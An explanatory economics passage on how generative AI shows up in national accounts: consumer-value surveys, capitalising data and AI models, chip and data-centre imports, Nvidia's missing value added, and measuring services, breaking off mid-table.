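The mean is the right figure for a national total, since a few people may get enormous value from these tools. But it relies on the least reliable answers. In March 2026, 12 percent of users turned down even $500, and they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean. Nobody was going to pay them, so they lost nothing by refusing. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation caps each person's valuation at $500. The Facebook estimates used the median to keep extreme answers from dominating, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Wording or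 sampling also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson's slides give a median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, which is more than twice the later median for all AI tools together.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase since then came from new users. Taken at face value, the year's increase of $67 billion would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth, more than either estimate for Facebook.

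Some of this value is already in GDP. If a free chatbot helps an accountant finish more tax returns, GDP includes the extra returns, though the accounts don't show that an AI company helped produce them. GDP misses the value people get from free chatbots outside work. In the March 2026 survey, 51 percent of users didn't use AI for work at all. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in about a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people on individual plans have since used it more often and for a wider range of tasks.

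It is less clear what people gain from this. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used American households' browsing records and found that people at home used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks such as education and job hunting. Adopters spent as much time as before on productive activities online and more time on online leisure. The study concludes that ChatGPT freed up time by making productive tasks quicker. That is plausible, but browsing records show how long people spend on a task, not how much they get done. The extra leisure also can't have come from productive time online, because that didn't shrink.

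Counting unpaid household work might not capture the gain either. If the work is valued by the hour, measured output falls when a chatbot or a dishwasher saves time. Brookings' *Counting AI* suggests treating AI in the home as household capital, like a washing machine, and measuring the services it provides.

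## How are software, data and AI models counted?

Software, data and AI models can last for years, like machines, but for a long time national accountants treated them as intermediate inputs rather than investment.

Accountants expense an outlay when they treat it as a running cost and capitalise it when they treat it as an investment. Suppose a delivery firm sells households deliveries worth 500 and buys a route-planning program from a software company for 50. Neither firm buys anything else.

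| | Program expensed | Program capitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery firm's output | 500 | 500 |
| Its intermediate inputs | 50 | 0 |
| Its value added | 450 | 500 |
| Software house's value added | 50 | 50 |
| **GDP** | **500** | **550** |
| Household consumption | 500 | 500 |
| Investment | 0 | 50 |

If the delivery firm's own programmers write the program for 50 in wages, the two totals are the same as before. When statisticians expense the work, GDP is 500, because the wages come out of the firm's profit and add nothing to its output. When they capitalise it, they add 50 to the firm's output, as if it had sold the program to itself, which raises both its profit and GDP by 50.

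Capitalising adds less to GDP when a government does the work. Statisticians already value government output at cost, so the wages of a tax office's programmers are in GDP either way. Capitalising their program adds only its yearly depreciation.

### How the boundary moved

The SNA first counted software as an asset in its 1993 edition, along with mineral exploration and original works of entertainment (van de Ven, 2022). The 2008 edition added research and development (R&D). The United States added software to its accounts in 1999 and R&D in 2013 (Fernald, 2026, *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"*). R&D now makes up about 3 percent of American GDP. When statisticians add a new type of asset, they also recalculate earlier years so that the change doesn't look like a sudden burst of growth.

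Data took longer to be counted. The 2008 SNA included the cost of arranging data in a database but not the cost of obtaining the data. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* explains that the drafters thought of data as information that existed before anyone wrote it down, and they didn't want to capitalise knowledge by accident. The odd result was that buying a database of aerial photographs of the country counted as investment, but a company that took the same photographs for its own use had only incurred costs.

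The 2025 SNA treats data as something people produce by observing the world and digitally recording what they see. The records must bring their owner an economic benefit, and to count as an asset they should remain in use for more than a year. Fernald points out that Sears, Roebuck was in effect a data company a century ago, but its records would not count because they were on paper.

The rule also applies when people let a website collect their data. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, does not count clicking "agree" as production. If a company pays people for permission to collect their data, statisticians record the payment as a distribution of income, like rent, and include it in the cost of the company's data.

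### What remains outside

Economists have long argued that the SNA should count more kinds of spending as investment. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel, in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), reasoned that a firm invests whenever it gives up something now to produce more later. That definition covers buying new equipment, but also training staff to use it, advertising that builds a brand over several years, and reorganising a company so that it runs better. The SNA treats the last three as running costs.

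By this wider standard, the American accounts omitted about $800 billion of business investment a year as of 2003, and more than $3 trillion of accumulated assets, according to figures cited by Brookings. Adding R&D to the accounts closed part of that gap. Using a European research database called INTANProd, Fernald estimates that the intangible investment still left out of American GDP equaled about 9.5 percent of GDP in 2022.

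National accountants have reasons for not counting training, advertising and reorganisation as investment. A trained worker can leave, so it isn't clear that the firm owns the asset. Advertising may only move customers from one firm to another, which is an investment for the firm that gains them but adds nothing for the country. Nobody has good records of how long a reorganisation lasts. But leaving this spending out distorts measured productivity when the spending changes quickly, as it may when firms adopt AI.

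### The productivity J-curve

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce 10 a year. In year 2, it takes ten of them off their usual work to reorganise the business around a new AI system. In year 3, those ten return to their old jobs, and the business produces 5 percent more than it did in year 1.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 100 | 0 |
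| Recorded output per worker | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Full output per worker | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by nearly 17 percent. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape it makes on a chart. The company was actually just as productive in year 2 as in year 1, but a tenth of its output was a better way of working, which nobody recorded. The extra output in year 3 is the return on that investment.

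Growth accounting, the standard method of explaining growth, goes wrong in both years. It works out how much of the growth in output came from additional labour and capital, and attributes the rest to total factor productivity (TFP), which is supposed to reflect better technology and organisation. If statisticians overlook an asset, they miss some output while firms are building it and some capital while firms are using it. They understate TFP growth by roughly

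n × (growth of hidden investment − growth of recorded output) − r × (growth of hidden capital − growth of recorded inputs)

where n is the share of hidden investment in total output and r is the share of total income that the hidden assets earn. In the early years of a technology, firms invest heavily and have few assets in use, so the first term is larger and TFP growth looks too low. Later the investment levels off while the accumulated assets keep growing, and TFP growth looks too high. If everything grows at the same rate, both terms are zero, however much investment statisticians miss.

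Companies adopting AI spend on things that statisticians count as expenses rather than investment. Brookings lists libraries of prompts, internal tests of models, retraining and redesigned workflows. Channels Television's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026) reports estimates by the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization that investment in intangibles as a whole grew by 5.5 percent a year after inflation from 2020 to 2025, compared with 3.2 percent for buildings and equipment. Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, cites her own work with colleagues, which attributes about half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software R&D. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and software and R&D are already in the accounts, so this finding is not evidence of a J-curve.

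As a rough calculation, if recorded GDP grows by 2 percent in a year and true growth is 2.5 percent, hidden investment would have to rise from Fernald's 9.5 percent of GDP to about 10 percent by the end of the year. In an economy the size of America's in 2024, firms would have to spend roughly $160 billion more on retraining, reorganisation and the like than if such spending had kept pace with GDP. They would have to add a similar amount the next year to hide another half a percentage point of growth. This is possible during a rapid change in how offices work, but nobody has measured it. Disappointing productivity figures could mean that firms are investing heavily in ways nobody records, or that AI isn't helping them much yet.

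### What happened when BEA counted data

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has tried counting as an asset the data that American organisations compile for their own use. Nobody sells this data, so it has no market price. In the BEA working paper *Toward Economics Statistics On* (March 2026), Santiago Calderón estimates the value of each year's new data by adding up its production costs.

The method starts with wages. For each occupation, BEA estimates an involvement rate, the share of working time spent producing lasting data. The rate is 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators, 30 percent for accountants and 10 percent for software developers. BEA then multiplies that share of the labour cost by a mark-up to cover computers, offices, purchased services and profit. The mark-up is the ratio of output to labour cost in the data processing and computer programming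 industries. If a bank's accountants cost $1 million a year and the mark-up is 2, the bank has invested $1 million × 0.30 × 2 = $600,000 in data.

The involvement rates are the weakest part. They come mostly from the share of job advertisements for an occupation that list a relevant skill. An advertisement can list database management without stating whether it takes one hour a week or thirty. BEA also adjusts the rates to avoid counting the same work twice. If the advertisements suggest a rate of 40 percent, but a fifth of the people in that occupation mainly do R&D, BEA lowers the rate to 32 percent.

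On this basis, American organisations invested $875 billion in their own data in 2024, or about 3 percent of GDP. An earlier BEA estimate by Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022) was $186 billion for businesses in 2021. The newer estimate includes government and covers a later year, but most of the gap must come from the method. Those two differences can't explain a gap this large, especially since BEA no longer counts the work of analysing data.

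Including data has a much smaller effect on growth than on the level of GDP. BEA assumes that data loses a third of its value each year, and this depreciation came to about 2.5 percent of GDP in both 2002 and 2024. Data was already a large part of the economy at the start of the period, so including it raises average growth by only 0.07 percentage points a year.

Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, used the new estimates to redo the growth accounting for 2002 to 2024:

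| Contribution to annual GDP growth (percentage points) | Published accounts | With data as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| IT-related capital | 0.380 | 0.513 |
| Other capital | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| TFP | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| **GDP growth** | **2.203** | **2.275** |

The contribution of IT-related capital rises by about a third, partly because the economists class data as IT capital. The contributions of most other inputs shrink slightly, since each now has a smaller share of total income.

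These figures also measure both sides of the J-curve for a single asset. Counting data adds 0.072 points to output growth and 0.096 points to the combined contribution of labour and capital, so TFP growth falls by 0.024 points. On balance, American firms were on the later part of the curve for data in these two decades, and the published accounts slightly overstated productivity growth. The correction is tiny, even though new investment in data is worth 3 percent of GDP each year, because firms built up their data fairly steadily. A large J-curve would require a much more abrupt change.

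The effect of capitalising data varies widely across industries around the national average. Santiago Calderón finds that it raises annual growth by 0.29 points for company head offices, 0.14 for private education and 0.10 for finance, but makes almost no difference for retail trade. The information industry, which includes many internet companies, gains only 0.02 points, perhaps because it had built up much of its data early.

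Counting data as an asset lowers measured total factor productivity (TFP) growth in computer systems design, electronics, publishing and oil extraction, where Samuels and colleagues think earlier figures attributed gains from data to better technology. It raises TFP growth in education and legal services, because those industries' newly counted output grew faster than their newly counted inputs.

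### A model's training in the accounts

The 2025 SNA counts an AI model as a kind of software, but it still classifies a tractor with built-in AI as a tractor. It names AI in the title of the software category and encourages countries to report it as an "of which" item, a line showing how much of the total is AI.

Suppose an AI lab spends 100 on training a model that it will keep for several years. It pays 20 in wages, 70 to rent computers from a cloud provider and 10 for access to other companies' data. For simplicity, assume that the suppliers buy nothing from anyone else and that the lab has no sales yet.

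| | Training expensed | Training capitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Model counted as output | 0 | 100 |
| Rented computing and data | 80 | 80 |
| Lab's value added | −80 | 20 |
| Lab's wages | 20 | 20 |
| Lab's operating surplus | −100 | 0 |
| Suppliers' value added | 80 | 80 |
| **GDP** | **0** | **100** |

If statisticians treat the training as a running cost, the lab's loss cancels out everything its suppliers earned, as with the free chatbot whose costs investors covered. If they treat it as investment, the lab has produced an asset worth 100. If the rented computers are abroad, the 70 spent on them is an import, so the model adds only 30 to GDP, although investment is still 100.

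When a lab rents computers by the hour, the rent is an intermediate input and becomes part of the model's cost. But if the lab signs a long contract for dedicated servers and bears the risk of running them, it counts as their owner under the United Nations draft. Statisticians then record the servers as the lab's investment and include their depreciation, instead of the rent, in the model's cost.

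The SNA's guidance on training data is less settled. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for the new edition from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, proposes recording the cost of compiling a training dataset under data and leaving it out of the model's value, to avoid counting it twice. The United Nations draft allows an exception for data that has no other use. Total investment should be the same under either rule, but countries that follow different rules could report quite different figures for AI.

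A model starts to depreciate once the lab has finished it. BEA writes off a third of software's remaining value each year, so an asset of 100 is worth 67 after one year, 44 after two and 30 after three. Depreciation lowers net domestic product but not GDP. The United Nations draft suggests assuming a long life for many AI programs, because they can learn from experience while in use. That reasoning applies less well to today's leading models, which their developers often replace within a year, than to a program that learns the tastes of a shop's customers. If a lab retires its model after a year, the accounts will still show an asset of 67, although some of the knowledge behind the old model may carry over to the next one.

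Customers' payments for AI software can also be treated differently depending on the contract, even when the software and the price are the same. A business that pays month by month has bought a service, which statisticians subtract as an intermediate input. If it takes out a one-year licence that renews automatically, the draft treats the licence as an asset.

In practice, statisticians may not see a lab's computing bill. BEA values in-house software much as it values data, by multiplying wages by a mark-up that covers other costs. With a mark-up of 2, the lab's 20 in wages would become 40 of software, not 100. Wages are the largest cost for most programming firms but a small part of the cost of training a large model, so a mark-up based on ordinary programming firms will be too low. The official figures for in-house software don't show a boom. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual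 Property Products* (2025) puts American firms' investment in it at $97.4 billion in 2024, less than 5 percent more than in 2023. Some spending on training may be counted as R&D instead.

### Why cost is a poor guide to value

Even when measured accurately, the cost of training a model is a poor guide to what the model is worth. Suppose two labs each spend 100 on a model. One model earns 500 over its life, and the other turns out badly and goes unused. Under sum-of-costs valuation, statisticians record two assets of 100. The successful model's sales will enter GDP later, but they will look like a jump in productivity because the capital recorded behind them is so small.

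Cheaper methods cause a similar problem. If a lab learns to train an equally good model for 50 instead of 100, investment measured in current prices halves although the asset is just as useful. A good deflator would correct this by recording a fall in the price of models, but Brookings notes that statisticians often use general software price indexes, which can miss such changes. Improvements made after training cost little and may not be recorded. If better tools double what a model can do for its users, its recorded value stays the same.

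Coyle and Poquiz object to valuing data at cost for the related reason that doubling a model's training data does not make it twice as good. Corrado replies that this matters little for the national total, because the total combines data assets of different ages and uses, and their peculiarities tend to average out. This is a good defence for customer records held by thousands of companies, but it is weaker for the most advanced AI models, because only a few labs train them and a single success or failure can make up much of the total.

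The main alternative to valuing a model at cost is to value it by the income its owner expects to earn from it. GDP would then depend partly on investors' hopes, and a change of mood in the stock market could look like a change in production. Cost is probably the better choice for GDP because it measures money someone has already spent. But economists who want to know how much AI adds to productive capacity should not rely on the cost-based figure for the stock of models.

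Corrado calls the SNA's separate line for AI "next to useless". Microsoft now sells its Office software with an AI assistant built in, and a statistician could count the assistant as new AI software or as an improvement to an old product. As more programs include some AI, the figure on that line will depend more on such choices.

### When the new rules take effect

The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a resolution adopted that June, recommends the new edition to all member states but can't compel them to use it. The target for implementing it is 2029–2030. That would be about as quick as the American accounts, which adopted the software change six years after the 1993 edition and the R&D change five years after the 2008 edition.

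BEA's data estimates are still experimental and do not affect published GDP. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* presents them as a preview for comment, and the involvement rates, depreciation and prices are all still under discussion. AI models don't have to wait for the 2025 SNA, as data does, because the existing rules already cover them as software. The new edition gives them a separate line, but until countries adopt it, much of whatever model training statisticians capture will remain mixed in with payroll systems and other programs.

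## Where does spending on AI chips and data centers show up in GDP?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that American companies spend roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres, computers and communications equipment. All of this counts as investment. But most of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the spending adds much less to GDP than its size suggests.

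### One rack of chips in the accounts

A rack with 72 AI chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, costs about $4.5 million to install, according to Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. Two-thirds of that buys the rack, and the rest pays for land, the building, power supply and cooling. Furman assumes that about 90 percent of the spending on computers goes to imports, but only 10 percent of the spending on construction. With those shares, and ignoring the land, the accounts would show:

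| $ million | Investment | Imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| Building, power and cooling | 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| **Total** | **4.50** | **2.85** | **1.65** |

The true addition to GDP is probably smaller, because some of the power and cooling equipment comes from abroad too. Software for the data centre also counts as investment, and if American programmers write it, there is no import to subtract.

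*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from American GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026. Without those imports, the matching investment would have disappeared too, so the estimate doesn't mean that growth would have been higher than the actual 4.3 percent.

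Once the rack is running, its owner can rent it out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and spend about $0.2 million a year operating it. The effect on GDP depends on who pays the rent. If a foreign company rents the rack, the rent counts as an export. If an AI lab rents it to train a model, the rent becomes part of the lab's investment. If an insurer rents it, the rent is an intermediate input, so GDP rises only if the computing helps the insurer produce more.

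At these prices, a fully rented rack pays for itself in about a year. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that sales of computing could soon add about as much to GDP as building the data centres did. Their conclusion assumes that most of the computing goes to final users, and they acknowledge that nobody has data on that. The assumption will become less likely to hold as more ordinary businesses buy AI services.

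### The Federal Reserve economists' estimate

The American accounts have no line for AI investment, so economists have to assemble one from broader categories. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July, combine software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripherals. They then subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. For each category, they calculate approximately

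contribution to growth = 4 × share of GDP × real growth over the quarter

If computers make up 1 percent of GDP and investment in them grows by 10 percent in a quarter, they contribute about 4 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. The 4 converts quarterly growth to an annual rate. The full formula adds a tiny correction for compounding.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports the results for two quarters. The first figure for 2026 in this table comes from adding the import drag back to the net contribution:

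| Percentage points of annual growth | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| **Net contribution** | **0.14** | **0.73** |

According to figures available in July, the economy grew at a 2.1 percent rate in the first quarter of 2026, so AI-related investment supplied about a third of the growth even after subtracting imports. In the previous quarter, imports had offset most of its contribution.

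These figures could overstate or understate AI spending. They include a good deal of unrelated spending, because software investment covers payroll programs and power facilities also serve factories and homes. They leave out communications equipment, which data centres need a lot of, because that category also includes mobile phones.

The import adjustment is rough too. Households buy some of the imported computers, and those don't belong in an estimate of investment. Soto and colleagues therefore scale down the import drag by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If capital goods make up 60 percent of those imports, they subtract only 60 percent of the drag. But much of the recent growth in computer imports has come from servers, and companies buy nearly all servers. The adjustment therefore probably subtracts too little, which would make the net contributions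 too high.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of AI's share of American growth in the first half of 2025 range from under a quarter to nearly all of it. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Furman added that the economy would probably have grown even without this investment.

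His calculation didn't subtract imports. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted them, the contribution of technology investment in the first quarter of 2025 fell from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution after subtracting imports was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put technology investment's share of growth over the nine months at around 20 percent, although their quarterly figures imply about 15 percent. American consumers contributed much more, adding 1.7 points in the second quarter and 2.4 in the third.

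A category's share of growth also looks larger when total growth is weak. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. A category that adds 1.5 points accounts for over 90 percent of growth at that average rate, but only about a third of growth at 4.3 percent. S&P Global used a different total, attributing 80 percent of the growth in private domestic demand to data centres and related technology. That total includes what Americans spend on imports, so imports did not have to be subtracted.

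Adding up value added by industry gives a different answer from adding up spending, because it also counts what existing data centres sell. Using this method, Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or around 40 percent of growth in those six months. But these figures also include plenty of work unrelated to AI.

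Much of the quarterly variation comes from the timing of imports. Computer imports rose at an annual rate of 236 percent in the first quarter of 2025, partly because companies were hurrying to beat new tariffs, but at only 24 percent in the third. If a company leaves imported servers in a warehouse until the next quarter, the accounts first record them as an addition to inventories. An estimate that ignores inventories therefore subtracts the import in one quarter and doesn't count the matching investment until a later one.

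Imports surged again in the third quarter of 2026, and Kommersant links this to another approaching tariff. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth that quarter as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that memory chips and some other data center inputs have become more expensive. Estimates in current dollars therefore overstate how much more equipment companies are installing.

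Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how large the economy would be without the data centres, which none of these calculations shows. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that 75 percent of this excess went to imports. In the simulation, the excess raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Adding the related stock market boom raised the effect on GDP to 0.6 percent, because people spend more when their shares rise.

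The model also includes effects that adding up spending categories leaves out. Extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to set higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing. Furman's result depends on how well the model captures those reactions, and it excludes any productivity gains from AI. His 0.3 percent is a difference in the level of GDP after more than two years. The Federal Reserve economists' 0.73 points is an annual rate for a single quarter, so that quarter's contribution adds less than 0.2 percent to GDP.

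### Nvidia's missing profit

All the estimates that subtract imports rely on the recorded value of those imports and of American exports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, argues in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) that the accounts leave out most of the value Nvidia adds to its chips.

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories, so it pays contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan to make them. Economists call such a company a factoryless producer. Nvidia then sells the chips to foreign server makers, which sell finished servers to American data centre owners.

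In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays its foreign contractors $10,000 for each chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre owner then pays $50,000 for the chip as part of a server. Foreign companies added $20,000 of the $50,000, and Nvidia added $30,000.

| Per chip | As recorded | As it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
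| Exports (Nvidia's value added) | $0 | +$30,000 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| **GDP** | **$0** | **+$30,000** |

Subtracting the full price of the server would be correct if statisticians had already counted Nvidia's contribution as an export. They didn't, because no chip left the United States, so the subtraction removes American value that was never added to GDP.

If a French data centre bought the same server, the American accounts would show no investment and no import, but Nvidia's $30,000 export would still be missing.

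GDP does include the cost of designing the chip, which counts as investment in research and development. Epoch AI compares this to counting the construction of a furniture factory but not the furniture it makes.

In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues warned in a footnote that the national accounts might understate the value added of American companies that make their hardware abroad, though they didn't estimate by how much. Epoch AI suggests that earlier work had missed this problem, which is slightly too strong.

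### Where the value might have appeared

US exports of computers and peripherals rose from around $50 billion a year in 2023 to over $150 billion in 2026, but imports rose from about $150 billion to nearly $600 billion. Epoch AI attributes most of the export growth to foreign-made parts that enter the United States, go to countries such as Mexico for assembly and come back inside servers. These figures come from customs records, which don't count the sale of a chip as an export if the chip is already abroad, as most of Nvidia's are.

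The value doesn't appear among exports of intellectual property either, because Nvidia pays TSMC to make chips from its designs, and TSMC pays nothing for the designs. American exports of intellectual property did rise by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but about 65 percent of the increase came from tax havens such as Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg, not from Taiwan. Nvidia's pre-tax earnings in the United States were also much larger than that increase, at about $120 billion in the year to January 2026. Other service exports are no more likely to include the value, since Nvidia sells finished chips and exports of computer services didn't rise by a matching amount.

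The accounts also have a category called merchanting, for goods that a company buys abroad and resells abroad in the same condition. Nvidia's chips don't qualify because Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon, which contractors test and package before it sells them. BEA records less than $1 billion a year of net exports in this category.

Taiwan doesn't count the value either. Its statisticians correctly record only what Nvidia pays TSMC and other local companies. The rest of Nvidia's value added is therefore missing from the combined GDP of all countries, as well as from America's.

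Epoch AI asked BEA to confirm its analysis. BEA replied that it lacks information on the materials foreign contractors buy from other foreign companies, and on the finished goods they ship to customers in third countries. Customs forms don't record these transactions "as the goods do not cross the US border", and BEA said no other source does. The reply supports Epoch AI's explanation of why the value is missing, but BEA didn't estimate how much is missing.

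Most other American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. When Apple imports an iPhone, the import price is only what Apple paid the foreign factory, so Apple's markup on American sales enters GDP. For sales in other countries, Apple's foreign subsidiaries usually send the markup back as a payment for intellectual property, which counts as an export. The markup is left out of GDP only when a company makes, alters and sells its product abroad without a separate payment for the design.

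### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates that leaving out Nvidia has understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Nobody observes the missing transactions, so Epoch AI substitutes the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States, which averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025.

The effect on measured growth depends on how fast the missing amount rises. If it goes from $50 billion to $140 billion in a year, in an economy of $30 trillion, measured growth is 0.3 percentage points too low. If it then stays at $140 billion, measured GDP is still nearly half a percent too low, but growth is correct again.

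Operating profit is a reasonable but inexact substitute. If Nvidia imports some chips at cost and adds its margin on sales within the United States, GDP already includes that margin and the estimate is too high. But operating profit also excludes Nvidia's American costs of organising production, which should count as value added, so the estimate could be too low. The estimate also depends on where Nvidia books the profit.

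Including the next four largest American chip designers that own no factories would hardly change the result. Epoch AI also had an AI agent look for similar gaps across 414 industries. The agent attributed $140 billion to semiconductors and about $4 billion to everything else. Epoch AI checked a sample of the estimates and warns against relying on the $4 billion figure.

If Nvidia's profit kept growing exponentially, the gap would reach almost two percentage points of growth a year by the end of 2028, though this is only an extrapolation. In an economy of around $36 trillion, the missing profit would have to rise by more than $600 billion in one year, five times what Nvidia earned in the United States in the year to January 2026. Competition could reduce Nvidia's margins well before then, and its customers could switch to chips of their own design, which they can import at cost without creating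 a gap.

Even 0.3 points is smaller than many routine revisions to GDP. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. For the third quarter, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. But revisions go in both directions, and later data correct many early errors. Under the current rules, no later data will fill the Nvidia gap, and the error will be in the same direction as long as Nvidia's share of the economy keeps rising.

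Economists don't seem to have published a test of Epoch AI's estimate yet. If the estimate is right, Furman's assumption that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to foreign producers is too high, and the data centres have raised GDP by more than 0.3 percent. His estimate for unemployment might hardly change, though, because Nvidia can sell many more copies of a chip without hiring many more engineers.

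### The income does appear in GDI

Gross domestic income (GDI) includes Nvidia's wages, profits and taxes in the United States, even though GDP leaves out much of the output that paid for them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also publishes the average of GDP and GDI, which includes half of the amount missing from GDP.

GDI was 0.9 percent lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026, although it would be higher if Nvidia's missing value were the only difference between them. Epoch AI points to income that Americans don't report to the tax authorities, which BEA tries to correct for but may still underestimate. Adding Nvidia's missing value to GDP would widen the gap, so other errors in the accounts must be larger than this one.

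Growth rates are also inconclusive. In September, BEA's figures for the second quarter of 2026 showed GDI growing at 2.6 percent and GDP at 2.2 percent, a difference close to Epoch AI's estimate. By November, BEA had revised the GDI figure to 2.3 percent. For the third quarter, its figures are 4.4 percent for GDI and 4.3 percent for GDP. GDI grew slightly faster in both quarters, as we would expect if Epoch AI is right, but the differences are too small and change too much to confirm its argument.

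### The rule that would fix it

International guidelines already provide a solution. Under the previous edition of the International Monetary Fund's balance of payments manual, statisticians were supposed to record trade in goods when ownership changes, even if the goods never cross the owner's border. Nvidia's chip would then enter the American accounts as a $10,000 import from Taiwan and a $40,000 export to the server maker. The difference would add the missing $30,000 to GDP.

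BEA considered the rule in 2014 and said it had "no plans to introduce changes to core US economic accounts". One reason was the lack of data. Objectors also told the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees federal statistics, that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote US manufacturing. As of June 2026, BEA's manual still excluded these sales from exports.

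The 2025 editions of the International Monetary Fund's manual and the SNA explicitly class factoryless producers as manufacturers and their sales abroad as goods exports, whether or not anyone alters the goods in between. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the International Economic Accounts*, published in April 2026, lists planned changes for air fares, shipping, insurance and stock swaps, among other things, but none for factoryless production.

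Epoch AI suggests recording Nvidia's markup as an export of intellectual property to Taiwan instead. This fits what leaves the United States, a chip design, and avoids classifying Nvidia as a manufacturer. But it departs from the international standard and would mean recording a payment that TSMC never makes. Taiwan would also have to record a matching import, or the two countries' trade figures would disagree.

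The lack of data may be easier to overcome than the political objections. BEA already requires American companies to answer surveys on services trade and foreign investment. A few chip designers account for nearly all of the known gap, so asking them what they pay foreign contractors and earn from foreign sales could fill most of it.

### Ireland in 2015

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that the country's real GDP had grown by 26 percent in 2015. Employment had grown by only a few percent. Multinational companies had moved intangible assets such as patents to their Irish subsidiaries, largely for tax reasons, and the profits from those assets now counted as Irish production.

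Suppose an Irish subsidiary acquires the patents for a phone. It pays a factory in China 30 to make a batch and sells the phones in Germany for 100. Under the ownership rule, Ireland records 100 of exports and 30 of imports, so its GDP rises by 70. The phones never pass through Ireland, and the subsidiary may need only a few employees there.

Gross national income is also distorted. It subtracts the profits that belong to foreign owners, but those profits are what remains after depreciation. If the patents lose 50 of their value during the year, the foreign owner's profit is 20, and gross national income still rises by 50. Ireland therefore introduced modified gross national income, which also subtracts the depreciation of relocated intellectual property and of aircraft that leasing companies own, so it doesn't rise in this example.

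The rule that would add Nvidia's profit to American GDP also helped to inflate Ireland's. It assigns value to the country where the design's owner is resident, which works well as long as the engineers who produced the design are there too. If Nvidia transferred its designs to an Irish subsidiary but kept its engineers in California, the rule would credit most of its profit to Ireland, and American GDP and GDI would both lose that profit.

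## What happens to measured output when AI does paid work?

Statisticians can at least count imported servers, even if they miss part of the value added in making them. Much of the paid work AI does is office work with no natural unit, such as drafting contracts and answering customers. A screw factory can report how many screws it made, but a law firm has no equivalent number, because one contract may take an hour and another a month.

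### Measuring services without a unit

For most services, statisticians measure output by dividing what customers paid by a price index, so the result depends on what the index tracks. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs three hours to draft a contract. With AI, the lawyer needs only one hour, so the client's bill falls from $600 to $200.

| | Before | After, if the index follows contracts | After, if the index follows hourly rates |
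|---|---|---|---|
| Client's spending | $600 | $200 | $200 |
| Price index | 100 | 33.3 | 100 |
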